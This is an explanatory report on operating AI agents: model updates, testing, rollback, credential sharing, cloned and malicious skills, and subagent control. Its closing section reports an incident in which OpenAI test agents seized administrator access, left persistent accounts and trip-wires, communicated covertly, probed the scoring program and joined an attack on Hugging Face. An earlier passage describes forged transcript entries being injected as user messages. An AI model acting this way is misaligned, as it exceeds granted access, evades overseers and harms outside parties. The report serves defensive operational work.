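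Agents with no model name, by contrast, could change without anyone editing them. OpenAI's *Codex Models* explains that Codex uses a recommended model if nobody specifies one. In ChatGPT, the same label can later refer to a different model. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a forum user, ShaggyBeats, complained of getting no warning, but allowed that an email might have gone to a promotions folder. The reply explained that the Medium, High and Extra High settings now ran on GPT-5.6 Sol on eligible plans.

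Custom GPTs, the assistants that users configure inside ChatGPT, also follow ChatGPT's retirement dates. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it removed the model from ordinary chats and custom GPTs but kept it in the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT's menu on 12 June without notice, although OpenAI's deprecations page gave 10 August. The dates do not contradict each other because that page covers the API, but a maker who relied on it for ChatGPT would have expected the model to remain available for two more months.

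In late November, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex on 23 December, as TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports. That is 70 days after the retirement date for GPT-5.5, the model it replaced. OpenAI said that it would generally retire models two generations back, to free computing capacity for newer ones. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声*, some users objected that moving documents and settings to a new model does not reproduce the feel of the old one, and suggested keeping old models available for an extra charge. A team that spent October adapting its Codex agents to GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to adapt them again in December. OpenAI's notices and the press coverage do not include a count of the agents that failed or behaved differently.

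The API gives developers more time, but models there have end dates too. After OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, programs that still request it will get an error. Changing the model name may not be enough to fix them. TecAdmin points out that the replacement for GPT-5 rejects requests that set its reasoning effort to "none", and that two of the other replacements no longer offer the "minimal" setting. Teams that prepare early may also test a replacement that OpenAI later stops recommending. When OpenAI announced the shutdown in June, it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to GPT-5, but by December it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol.

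### Fixing a version, and what a version number covers

Developers can protect an agent from unannounced model changes by naming an exact release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* shows that the general name "gpt-5.5" points by default to a release dated 23 April 2026. An agent set to use the dated release should keep getting it even if OpenAI later points the general name to another one.

This keeps only the model constant. To keep the whole agent constant, the team also has to leave its instructions, tools, code and memory unchanged. Even then, the provider's systems can change. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a sign of an unannounced change in infrastructure. Ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure.

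A version number is a poor guide to how differently an agent will behave. Many software developers use a small step, such as 3.0 to 3.1, to indicate that existing programs should keep working, but model names offer no such assurance. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared models that judge whether a document answers a search query, using human judgements as the standard. Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the assessments that Llama 3 had got right. GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of those that GPT-4o Mini had got right with one prompt, but 11.5% with another. Compatibility therefore depends on each customer's instructions, so a provider cannot give a single figure for it that applies to every customer.

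### Testing the new version against the old

In a regression test, the team reruns its old tests on the new version and looks for tasks that used to work and no longer do. Running each test once is not enough. Suppose the help desk agent used to handle a certain request correctly 95% of the time, and the new version handles it correctly only 75% of the time. A single rerun would then have a 75% chance of passing and hiding the problem. Five reruns would still have about a 24% chance of all passing (0.75^5). Xu and Wu cite an experiment on small open models in which one run per question missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not.

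The team should compare results task by task, because a gain on password resets can offset a loss on refunds in the average. It should also check the exact format of any output that another program reads, how often the agent hands a case to a person, and how the agent performs over whole conversations. Kang and Wang tested an agent for human resources questions that passed their helpfulness threshold on single questions but scored 0.22 in longer conversations, against a threshold of 0.70. They used only nine such conversations, so the score is imprecise, but tests with single questions would have missed the problem.

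Testing only the tasks that an upgrade is likely to break would take less work, but nobody has found a dependable way to identify them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the two models' ratings of an answer worked better. The researchers suggest sending doubtful cases back to the old model, which is possible only while the provider still offers it.

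Teams should keep their tests outside the platform that hosts the agent. OpenAI scheduled both Agent Builder, its visual tool for making agents, and Evals, its platform for testing them, to close on 30 November 2026. Customers who used both had to move their agents and tests at the same time.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as the provider changes its model and reinstating it only after it passes a new evaluation, with no exceptions in the two highest risk tiers. Under Kang and Wang's scheme, the old version keeps working while the team tests the new one, and a registry releases the new version only if it passes. Kang and Wang's approach is better when the company has enough notice of the change, because the help desk stays open. Suspension is suitable when the model has already changed. Neither approach helps if nobody notices the change, so Kang and Wang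 also retest every agent that has gone more than seven days without an evaluation. That interval comes from a proof of concept with six agents, and a company could choose a different one.

### Staged release and rollback

Tests rarely cover everything that users ask, so a careful team releases a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose the help desk agent receives 2,000 requests a day and the new version mishandles one in 200. If the team sends it 5% of the requests, or 100 a day, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, on the first day and 92% within five days. The team can expect 2.5 failures in those five days, compared with 50 if it had released the new version to everyone. The benefit depends on somebody recognising the first failure, and a plausible wrong answer is harder to recognise than an error message.

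If the new version fails, the team can return to the old one, which is called rollback. Restoring the old code may be enough for a program that only displays information, but it may not be for an agent, which also has a memory and has acted on other systems.

Suppose the help desk agent saves its state at 10:00, with one customer's refund still to pay. A manager approves the refund, and the agent pays it at 10:05. At 10:10, the team discovers a fault and restores the state from 10:00. The agent's records now show the refund as unpaid, so the agent may pay it again. Restoring the state can also bring back approvals and permissions that are no longer valid. If the approval arrived before the save, the restored state shows it as unused, and the agent may use it for another payment. A permission that the security team cancelled after the save may also reappear, though it should not work if the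 database checks current permissions.

Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the management of agent state and a new opening for attackers. Li and colleagues compared coding agents with operating systems and found that the agents mostly lack transactions, which let a system either complete a group of changes or undo all of them. The checkpoints these products document restore only code and conversation, so they cannot unsend an email. In experiments, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a genuine user message when they resumed a session. Someone who can alter the saved records could therefore use a rollback to give the agent instructions.

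The remedy is to keep the record of external actions outside the state that a rollback restores. If every refund has a unique number, the payment system can block duplicates. The agent should look up its permissions in the live system rather than in its saved records. Some mistakes need a new action, such as asking a customer to return a duplicate payment, rather than a restored state. The team also has to stop the new version before starting the old one. Li and colleagues found that an agent can report a task as stopped while the underlying process is still running.

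Going back to an earlier version may also lose more than it recovers. In the experiment on search judgements, returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would have lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct assessments, over three times the loss from upgrading. The researchers found that this can happen whenever an upgrade improves results overall. If one function of the help desk agent fails after an upgrade, switching off that function may do less damage than returning the whole agent to its earlier version.

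### When to fix a version and when to update

Test results stay useful when a company keeps its agent on a fixed version. Xu and Wu's figures show that even a better model fails some tasks that the older one completed, and a company cannot know in advance which of its own tasks will be affected. But an agent on a fixed version misses improvements, including safety improvements. TechRadar reports that OpenAI claims GPT-6.2 Sol is better than its predecessor at protecting teenagers from unsafe conversations. A company that runs a service for teenagers on an older model would miss that improvement.

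The only figures here suggest that a long wait need not make the eventual update more disruptive. On the mathematics questions, Xu and Wu found that 23% changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 15% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because some gains and losses cancelled out. On following instructions, the figure for the direct update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol was 24%, slightly higher than for either single step. A team that skipped GPT-5.5 would have had one round of changes to deal with instead of two. These figures cover one sequence of three models and don't show the effect of waiting several years.

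For an agent that can pay refunds or change records, the better default is to lock it to one model version and update on a date the owner chooses, well before the provider's deadline. Security repairs to tools and surrounding code should not wait for that date, since the team can usually test them separately. An agent that only drafts text for a person to check can follow the provider's updates more freely. Owners whose platforms do not let them lock the version have to retest often. OpenAI can withdraw even a locked version early, because its six-month promise does not cover withdrawals for safety or compliance reasons. A company therefore needs a second, already tested model for any agent it cannot do without.

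## Sharing and republishing agents

Updating an agent changes what its existing users get. Sharing it brings in new users, and on some platforms can give them access to data they could not open themselves.

### When every user gets the maker's access

When an agent's tools use its maker's credentials, everyone who uses the agent gets the maker's permissions for whatever those tools can do. Suppose the support employee who made the help desk agent can read every customer record, and a colleague in marketing can read none. If the agent's database tool uses the support employee's credentials, the marketing colleague can get a customer record by asking the agent for it. The database would refuse the same request if the tool used the credentials of whoever was talking to the agent. Microsoft lists the use of the maker's credentials among ten common misconfigurations in the February 2026 post that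 describes the help desk agent.

The arrangement can also let one person get around a rule that requires two. For example, a company may want one employee to request a refund and another to approve it. If the approver builds an agent that runs on their own credentials and shares it, an employee could request a refund and then approve it through the agent. Makers often create this problem unintentionally. According to Microsoft, they use their own credentials for convenience while building or testing, or because a tool does so by default, and the setting stays in place after publication.

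The damage depends on how many people can use the agent. If only a 12-person support team uses it, and everyone on the team is already allowed to read customer records, the maker's credentials give nobody new access. If the maker shares it with all 3,000 employees, up to 2,988 more people can read the records. According to Microsoft, makers share agents with the whole organisation partly because it is quick and easy. Employees who don't know what the agent is for may trigger sensitive actions by accident, and an attacker who controls any employee's account can use the agent as a way in.

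If the agent requires no authentication, anyone with the link can use it, so an attacker doesn't need an account. Some makers turn off sign-in for a test and forget to turn it back on, and others think it is optional. In Microsoft's example, the maker removes sign-in from the help desk agent because only employees are supposed to use it, and the security team gets no alert. Microsoft counts more than half of its ten risks in this agent. Removing sign-in also makes the credential problem harder to avoid, because without a signed-in user, any tool that needs credentials has to use the maker's own or a shared key.

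Copilot Studio agents use the user's credentials by default, and makers who override this or turn off sign-in automatically get a warning. Administrators can block either change and limit how many people a maker can share an agent with. A company can also require an agent to pass a check before it moves from development to the environment where employees can find it. Microsoft recommends such checks mainly to catch keys pasted into an agent's logic, but a reviewer could also look for maker credentials and overly broad sharing.

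Warnings are the weakest of these remedies, because a maker who chose the setting for convenience can dismiss them. The default also doesn't suit every agent. One that runs overnight has no user present, so it needs its own system account with narrow permissions.

Microsoft calls these misconfigurations common but does not say what share of agents has any of them, and it sells the security product that detects them. Its post is good evidence that the problems occur but weak evidence of how often they occur. A company that uses the product can get its own figure by running the search queries published with the post.

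### Copied chatbots in the stores of 2024

A maker who publishes an agent in a public store can no longer choose its users, and strangers can publish copies of it under their own names. The first large studies of this practice date from 2024 and cover custom chatbots, such as those in OpenAI's GPT Store. Most of these chatbots could do much less than the help desk agent. *GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar, 2024) found that only 3% of about 334,000 custom GPTs could call outside services. The studies are therefore useful as history, but they do not measure how often people copy today's agents.

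Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, collected 785,129 apps from six platforms. They found 1,058 apps with identical instructions and 8,765 with identical descriptions, and counted 9,575 cloning cases in all. The 0.13% share with identical instructions is misleadingly low because only 42,544 apps had instructions long enough to compare (at least 50 characters). These included about 10,000 of the 662,000 apps from the GPT Store.

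To find copies with small changes, the researchers calculated the edit distance between two sets of instructions. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. They converted it into a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Pairs counted as near-duplicates if they scored at least 0.95 and were not exact matches. For example, two 500-character sets of instructions would count if fewer than 25 edits separated them.

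This measure misses copies with a moderate addition. If someone copies all 500 characters of an agent's instructions and adds a 60-character sentence, the edit distance is 60 and the longer text has 560 characters. The similarity is 1 − 60/560, or 0.89, which is too low for the copy to be detected. The measure also misses paraphrases and translations. It can also flag agents that do different jobs. Suppose two translation apps, possibly by the same author, have the same 500-character instructions except that one says "English" where the other says "Chinese". At most seven edits separate them, which gives a similarity of at least 0.986.

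Xie and colleagues therefore also compared the texts by meaning, using a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers and flagging pairs whose lists were very similar. This catches many paraphrases, but it may also flag short instructions that two people wrote independently for the same task. They applied the test only to instructions of 50 to 512 characters, and included exact matches.

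| Platform | Apps with near-identical wording | Apps with very similar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 22 of 10,358 (0.2%) | 92 of 1,930 (4.8%) |
| FlowGPT | 1,396 of 23,906 (5.8%) | 1,705 of 5,129 (33.2%) |
| All six platforms | 1,637 of 42,544 (3.8%) | 2,113 of 12,048 (17.5%) |

Xie and colleagues inspected a sample of 370 clones by hand and described 18 of them (4.9%) as malicious because they judged that these broke the platforms' rules. Most of the 18 promoted inappropriate content, and a few made fraudulent promises, but the researchers report no malware among them. They did not inspect a comparison group of original apps, so the figure cannot show that clones are worse than other apps.

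Apps with names that imitated popular ones (known as squatting) broke the rules more often, in 65 of 347 sampled cases (18.7%). But a matching name does not prove bad intent, because many makers choose obvious names. The researchers found 214 apps called "Prompt Engineer".

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, found less duplication. Of the 10,000 most-used GPTs in February 2024, 7,706 were still accessible, and the researchers obtained the instructions of 6,920 by asking the chatbots for them. They also compared instructions by meaning, using a different language model. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, 91 GPTs (1.2%) closely matched another, and 45 (0.6%) did at 0.95.

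Two differences in method explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues compared the popular GPTs only with one another, so they would have missed an obscure copy of a popular GPT. They also studied only GPTs, which run on OpenAI's platform, while 85% of the near-identical apps that Xie and colleagues found were on FlowGPT. In the GPT Store alone, both studies found few near-identical instructions. When Zhang and colleagues instead searched the whole store for matching names and descriptions, they found that more than 700 of the 10,000 GPTs shared a name and a very similar description with at least one other GPT.

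How easily a stranger can get an agent's instructions may matter more than any of these rates, because someone who has the instructions can rebuild much of the agent elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues got instructions from 90% of the accessible GPTs.

### Cloned and abandoned tools

Much of the research since 2025 concerns the parts that people share for building agents, mainly skills and MCP servers, the programs that provide MCP tools. People copy both. In *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skill files from the code-hosting site GitHub, 50.5% of the files are byte-for-byte copies of another. Zhu and colleagues found only 14.6% exact duplicates in their collection, possibly because they studied listings from one store, whereas *GitSkills* also includes copies that developers keep inside their own projects.

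Results on cloning among MCP servers depend on which features of the code researchers compare. In *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the code of 7,508 MCP projects, excluding pairs by the same developer, and then checked 100 pairs by hand. Of the pairs that scored high for shared vocabulary in the code, 60% were true clones, compared with 85% of those that scored high for similar structure. These percentages measure how reliable a high score is, not the share of all MCP servers that are clones.

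*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no near-duplicates among the package descriptions of the servers it sampled. By the paper's own account, this test has little power, because people may copy a server's code and rewrite its description. A store that compares only descriptions would miss such clones.

Many listings don't work. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) gathered 17,630 entries from several MCP markets and found that only 49.1% were valid. The others were abandoned, empty placeholders or unusable for other reasons. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. The paper attributes the decline mainly to failed deployments as the servers changed. Among servers with a series of releases, 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and 22.1%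 were no longer in use.

Skills disappear quickly too. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected more than 42,000 of them from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code introduced skills, and found that 17.3% pointed to projects that no longer existed. If the help desk agent depends on a skill whose author has left, nobody will fix the original, and the agent's owner may have to choose a replacement from several with similar names.

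### Malicious updates and the ClawHavoc campaign

A tool can also be harmless when a company reviews it and become harmful later. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) cites an earlier report about an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark. In September 2025, when the server had about 1,500 downloads a week, a new version began sending the attacker a copy of every email that agents sent through it. Users whose systems always ran the latest version started leaking email without noticing.

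*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) explains that a single option in a server's settings can make the host program fetch the newest package at every launch. Even a user who has read the code carefully may therefore run different code the next day.

The best-documented attack through a skill store is ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub, the main store for users of the OpenClaw agent. The security company Koi disclosed it on 1 February 2026. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koi examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824 as the store grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February a second security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which published 677. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

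Zhu and colleagues checked the malicious skills independently by decoding the disguised installation commands in their own collection. They found 22 distinct skills that installed the campaign's password-stealing program, and confirmed the match by comparing the attackers' server address with the published one. The 22 skills came from three accounts, and one skill appeared under two of them with identical malicious code.

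*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports a scan of an older copy of the whole ClawHub store. The researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, some of which may not belong to ClawHavoc, but did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills and finds that they reflect a few large campaigns. In 86.3% of the skills, an ordinary-looking task required the user or agent to install a fake extra component first.

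These counts are hard to compare because the researchers looked at different collections on different dates, and some of them counted a skill again each time an attacker republished it under a new name or account. The rate of malicious skills also varies between stores. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed by their behaviour that 157 (0.16%) were malicious, while Koi, which examined one store during an attack, first counted 12%. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity in the larger collection, so removing one publisher could change the rate considerably.

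### How far a repair reaches

When a public skill's author corrects a flaw, earlier copies keep the old text unless their owners update them. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the dated file histories in GitSkills to reconstruct which projects had copied skills from which others. The resulting network covers about 2.2 million cases in which a project acquired a skill.

Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. Seddik also looked at groups of projects that held identical copies of a skill. When the skill's text changed within a group, every project moved to the same new version in only 11.1% of cases. The odds of every project doing so were 3.3 times higher when one owner held all the copies, which supports the case for central management.

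One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 projects through twelve generations of copies. If those copies picked up corrections at the average rate, about 770 would keep the flawed text. This corresponds to a *cs* of about 0.2 in the earlier repair model.

Seddik compares the 20.9% with earlier research on copied code files, which received security fixes from their source in 47% to 84% of cases. That comparison probably makes skills look worse than they are, because Seddik counted edits of every kind and people have more reason to adopt a security fix than a change of wording. The exact share is also uncertain because the method for identifying sources is imperfect. In projects where an installation program had recorded the real source, Seddik's method identified the same source in only 26.7% of cases. In most of the other cases, it identified a large catalogue instead.

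### How far a takedown reaches

A takedown is most effective when the store's operator also runs the agent. Custom GPTs run on OpenAI's systems, so a GPT that OpenAI removes stops working everywhere, even if other sites still advertise it. Zhao and colleagues found that 134 of the 4,186 GPTs on one independent storefront were no longer accessible. They did not know why, but suspected that the creators or OpenAI had removed them.

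Users download skills and many MCP servers, so removing a listing has less effect. Stores do act on reports, and the platforms removed all 157 malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. But some stores don't hold the files they list. skills.sh lists skills stored in outside projects (*Context Matters*, 2026), and several MCP directories work the same way (*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, 2025). When such a store removes a listing, the code stays where it was and other stores can still link to it. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) counts 17 MCP marketplaces, one with more than 45,000 entries. A company that wants a copied tool taken down everywhere may have to ask each one.

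The takedown also does not delete copies people have already installed. If the help desk agent's maker downloaded a malicious skill on Monday and the store removed it on Tuesday, the skill would still be on the maker's computer. Deleting it would not undo a theft, so the company would also have to cancel every credential the skill could have read. Meanwhile, the attacker could upload the same skill again under a new name.

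### What stores can check

**Publisher verification** would make that return harder. At the time of ClawHavoc, anyone with a ClawHub account more than a week old could publish a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that no skill marketplace tied publications to verified identities, so nobody could tell the twelve accounts from honest newcomers beforehand. Verification also helps users recognise official tools. In 2025, two packages for connecting agents to the workplace chat service Slack had official-looking names, but Slack had published neither. However, identity checks may discourage volunteers who want to stay anonymous, and they do not prevent a verified publisher from making a mistake or losing control of an account.

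The digital signature on a **signed release** lets a user check that the release came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. According to *MCPGuard* (2025), current MCP software does not require signed versions, a record of changes or a check on where an update came from. Signatures would prevent a stranger from passing off a modified tool as the original, but they would not stop a publisher who turns malicious, because that publisher would sign the harmful version too.

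**Update notices** are a better defence against that kind of change. *MCP-38* (2026) observes that current MCP clients do not tell users when a tool's definition changes. If the help desk agent stayed on a reviewed version and its owner received a notice of each new one, the owner could inspect the change before accepting it. A notice about a flaw is just as useful to someone who has copied the tool, but the store can send it only if it has a record of who made copies.

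**Clone detection** can find copies that nobody declared. Xie and colleagues recommend that stores check for duplicates when makers submit an app. People need to review the matches, because a skill that resembles a malicious one is usually harmless. Zhu and colleagues examined skills that closely resembled the ClawHavoc ones and found that most contained only the legitimate text that the attackers had copied. Just three also contained the malicious code. A store that deleted every close match would mostly remove the work of people whom the attackers had copied.

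**Security scans** examine each skill separately. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), ClawHub scans skills after publication, using a database of known malware and an AI-assisted code check. Users may install a skill before the scan finishes. *Context Matters* notes that the high share of skills flagged by marketplaces could mean either that many skills are malicious or that scanners raise many false alarms.

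A store with few reviewers has to decide what to review first. Seddik tested several ways of choosing 100 projects to review, using data from before 1 April 2026 to choose them and later data to measure the result. The test covered high-risk skills, meaning those with powerful capabilities such as running programs, whether or not they were malicious. Removing these skills from the 100 projects that a model of copying ranked highest would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions, compared with 0.5% for the 100 projects with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Even the best choice in hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter, because roughly half of the later adoptions involved new skills. A new skill typically takes weeks to reach most of its eventual users, so reviewers do have some time.

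**Licence terms** set out what people may do with a copy but do not physically prevent them from doing anything else. Kim and colleagues, in their study of cloned tools, warn that copying can breach a licence or hide who wrote the code. A licence that requires credit to the original author makes copies easier to trace, and a breach gives the author a reason to ask a store to remove the copy. Attackers will ignore licence terms, so these are mainly useful against careless copying.

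### The case for open reuse

A store could avoid many of these problems by forbidding copies or hiding the contents of what it offers, but this would also make it harder for people to find and repair flaws. Zhu and colleagues could identify the ClawHavoc skills because anyone can read a public skill file, while Xie and colleagues had no usable instructions for most of the chatbots they collected. An outside company repaired its own copy of the database connector that Datadog reported, while the original package stayed flawed.

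Copies also keep working when the source disappears, so a company that had saved a copy of one of the deleted skills in *Agent Skills in the Wild* would still have it. Some copies are also improvements. Among skills that share a name with at least two others, Zhu and colleagues found a more complete version for 67%. They measured completeness by length, amount of code and coverage of instructions, so the more complete version may not be safer.

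Risky skills may also not spread especially well. Seddik found that skills with high-risk capabilities reached fewer projects than they would have if risk had no effect on their spread.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody may examine the public code. Developers widely copied Anthropic's flawed example database program, even though its code was public. Open reuse therefore needs someone to take responsibility for each copy. *@skills* (2026) proposes that users either follow a provider's skill, which the provider keeps up to date, or own a local copy and maintain it themselves.

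Users who get a tool's updates automatically receive repairs quickly, but they would also have received the malicious Postmark update. Users who keep their own copy avoid such updates but will probably miss repairs too, as most of the copies in Seddik's data missed later edits. Seddik recommends that platforms distribute references to numbered versions instead of loose copies. Users could then stay on a version they have reviewed and still see that a newer one exists.

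As with model updates, whether a company keeps its own copy of an outside tool or accepts the provider's updates should depend on how much harm the agent could do. If the agent can read customer records or pay refunds, the company should keep a reviewed copy of each outside tool and make one person responsible for checking the source and testing fixes. For a tool that only formats text, with no access to data or credentials, the company can accept updates as the provider releases them, since a bad one could do little harm.

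## Agents that create other agents or copy themselves

People or platforms made the copies described so far, but agents can also start other agents, leave processes running or copy themselves. These cases call for different controls:

- An agent starts subagents to do parts of its task, as its developers intended.
- An agent leaves something behind, such as a scheduled task or a user account, that still works after the agent has stopped.
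- An agent copies itself to another machine without permission.

The evidence from real use is uneven. Subagents are an ordinary product feature, but the best evidence on what agents leave behind comes from one large incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Researchers have had agents copy themselves in controlled tests, but there is little evidence that agents do so elsewhere.

### What a subagent inherits

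Suppose a manager asks the help desk agent to check 400 old refunds for mistakes. The agent could start four subagents and give each 100 refunds. Each subagent is a separate instance with its own instructions, and may also have its own memory and credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company trains and deploys systems in which several agents work on one task through a collaboration tool.

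A subagent's authority should be no wider than its parent's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) traces authority from the user through the company that runs the agent, the main agent and the subagent to the tool. In a well-designed system, each step allows only actions that the previous step allowed. A subagent that checks refunds needs to read payment records but not to make payments, even if its parent can do both. A subagent whose credential gives it wider access than its parent has causes the same problem as a shared agent that runs on its maker's credentials.

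Narrow permissions for each subagent do not limit what a group of them can do together. If the help desk agent may pay $500 in refunds a day, and 20 subagents each inherit that limit, they can pay $10,000 a day without any of them exceeding it. Surapani and colleagues name limits on this kind of combined action as one of the two main gaps in current systems. The other is enforcement at the moment an agent calls a tool.

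The parent agent writes the subagent's instructions during the task, so no reviewer has seen them. If the parent leaves out a rule, such as a ban on acting on accounts under investigation, the subagent runs without it. A company should therefore build such rules into the tools the subagent uses, which can then block a forbidden request whatever instructions the subagent has.

**Budgets** can multiply. If every agent may start up to *b* subagents, and there may be *d* levels below the original agent, the largest possible tree has

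1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

agents. With four subagents each and three levels, that is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. If each agent has its own $10 spending limit, the manager's request can cost $850. If each subagent's budget comes out of its parent's, the request can cost no more than $10.

### Stopping a whole tree

Stopping a parent agent may leave its subagents running, because a subagent that runs as a separate process, with its own instructions and credential, can finish its work without the parent. If the platform doesn't record which agent started which, the help desk team will not know what else to stop. A subagent may also start another one after the team has listed the agents to stop but before it has stopped them all.

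A safer procedure is to block new starts across the whole tree of agents, cancel their credentials, stop their processes and then check, without relying on the agents' own reports, that the processes have ended.

Limits set in advance make this easier, but each one leaves a gap.

| Limit on the tree | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Chains of delegation too long to follow | Hundreds of subagents at one level |
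| Total number | Runaway growth and cost | A few subagents with too much access |
| Lifetime | Subagents that outlast the task | Harm within the time allowed |
| Inherited permissions | Actions that the user could not take directly | Many permitted actions that add up to harm |

In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) recommends several such limits on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. He proposes a cap on how many agents an agent may start, unless a person approves more at that moment. Permissions would expire by default and agents could not transfer them, so the platform would have to issue each subagent's permissions itself. Mallah also wants users to have one simple interface for stopping any agent, cancelling all its credentials and reviewing its actions. He says some deployments already limit how agents start other agents, but inconsistently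 and without a common standard. He gives no test results for these proposals.

A cap that is too low interrupts useful work and creates so many approval requests that people may start to approve them without reading them. A company can avoid this by basing the cap on normal use. If the help desk agent has never needed more than five subagents, a cap of ten will rarely interrupt anyone.

### What agents leave behind

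Suppose a customer asks the help desk agent to watch a delayed order, and the agent sets up an hourly check in the company's scheduling system. If that check has its own credential, it can keep running after the company retires the agent.

During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI gave its agents access to Artifactory, a store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained administrator rights over the store between 26 June and 4 July. They created a permanent user account and installed plugins that let them run commands. Staff found the account and plugins on 5 July while investigating an outage. They took the store offline, preserved its data and revoked the agents' credentials.

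Agents can also use what other agents have left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code in the store, left over from the earlier activity, and used them to regain administrator access. They did not need contact with the earlier agents to do this.

The next day, responders shut down six groups of containers that models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Ending the test runs alone would not have removed those accounts.

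*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents also left behind automatic "trip-wires". These collected information about the test's scoring program and sent it to other agents after the agent that set them had stopped. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

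OpenAI ran these tests without its usual production safeguards, on models with strong hacking skills. The incident is therefore good evidence of what agents can leave behind, but not of how often workplace agents do so. A company can reduce the risk by setting an expiry date on every task an agent creates and running the task under the agent's own identity, so that cancelling the agent's access also stops the task.

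### The 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate

The same tests led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they could all reach the package store. One agent got stuck on its task and left a request for help there, which other agents found.

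Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the store, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for information about how the test's scoring program worked. Many believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the effort they put into this was pointless. Impossible tasks were an important cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another.

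The agents also delegated work to one another, although none was another's subagent. One agent was designated to succeed the agent that had started the message board. While active, this successor sent about 10% of all assignments, and other agents passed on parts of them. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

Instances of an agent are separate only if the systems they share do not connect them. If a company runs 50 instances of a help desk agent, one instance can write a comment on a support ticket, and another can read that comment as an instruction. To check for this, the company can list every place where one instance can write and another can read. If it finds one, it should test the instances together as well as separately, because looking at each instance alone would miss failures that spread between them. This risk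 is in addition to the risk that copies fail together because they share a model.

OpenAI erased the agents' message board when it rebuilt the package store in early July, but by 8 July agents had found a new way to make one. Most of the attacking agents used an internal model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to this model, and deleting the messages could not undo what the model had learned.

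OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with this family of internal models had ended. On 29 July, OpenAI found that another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family was still receiving a little traffic, and shut it down. A company with far less capable agents can have the same problem if its inventory is incomplete.

Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and declined to join. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used ChatGPT's production software and instructions. An ordinary help desk agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way, although the figure comes from OpenAI's own test.

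The numbers of agents and messages are approximate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their investigation and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

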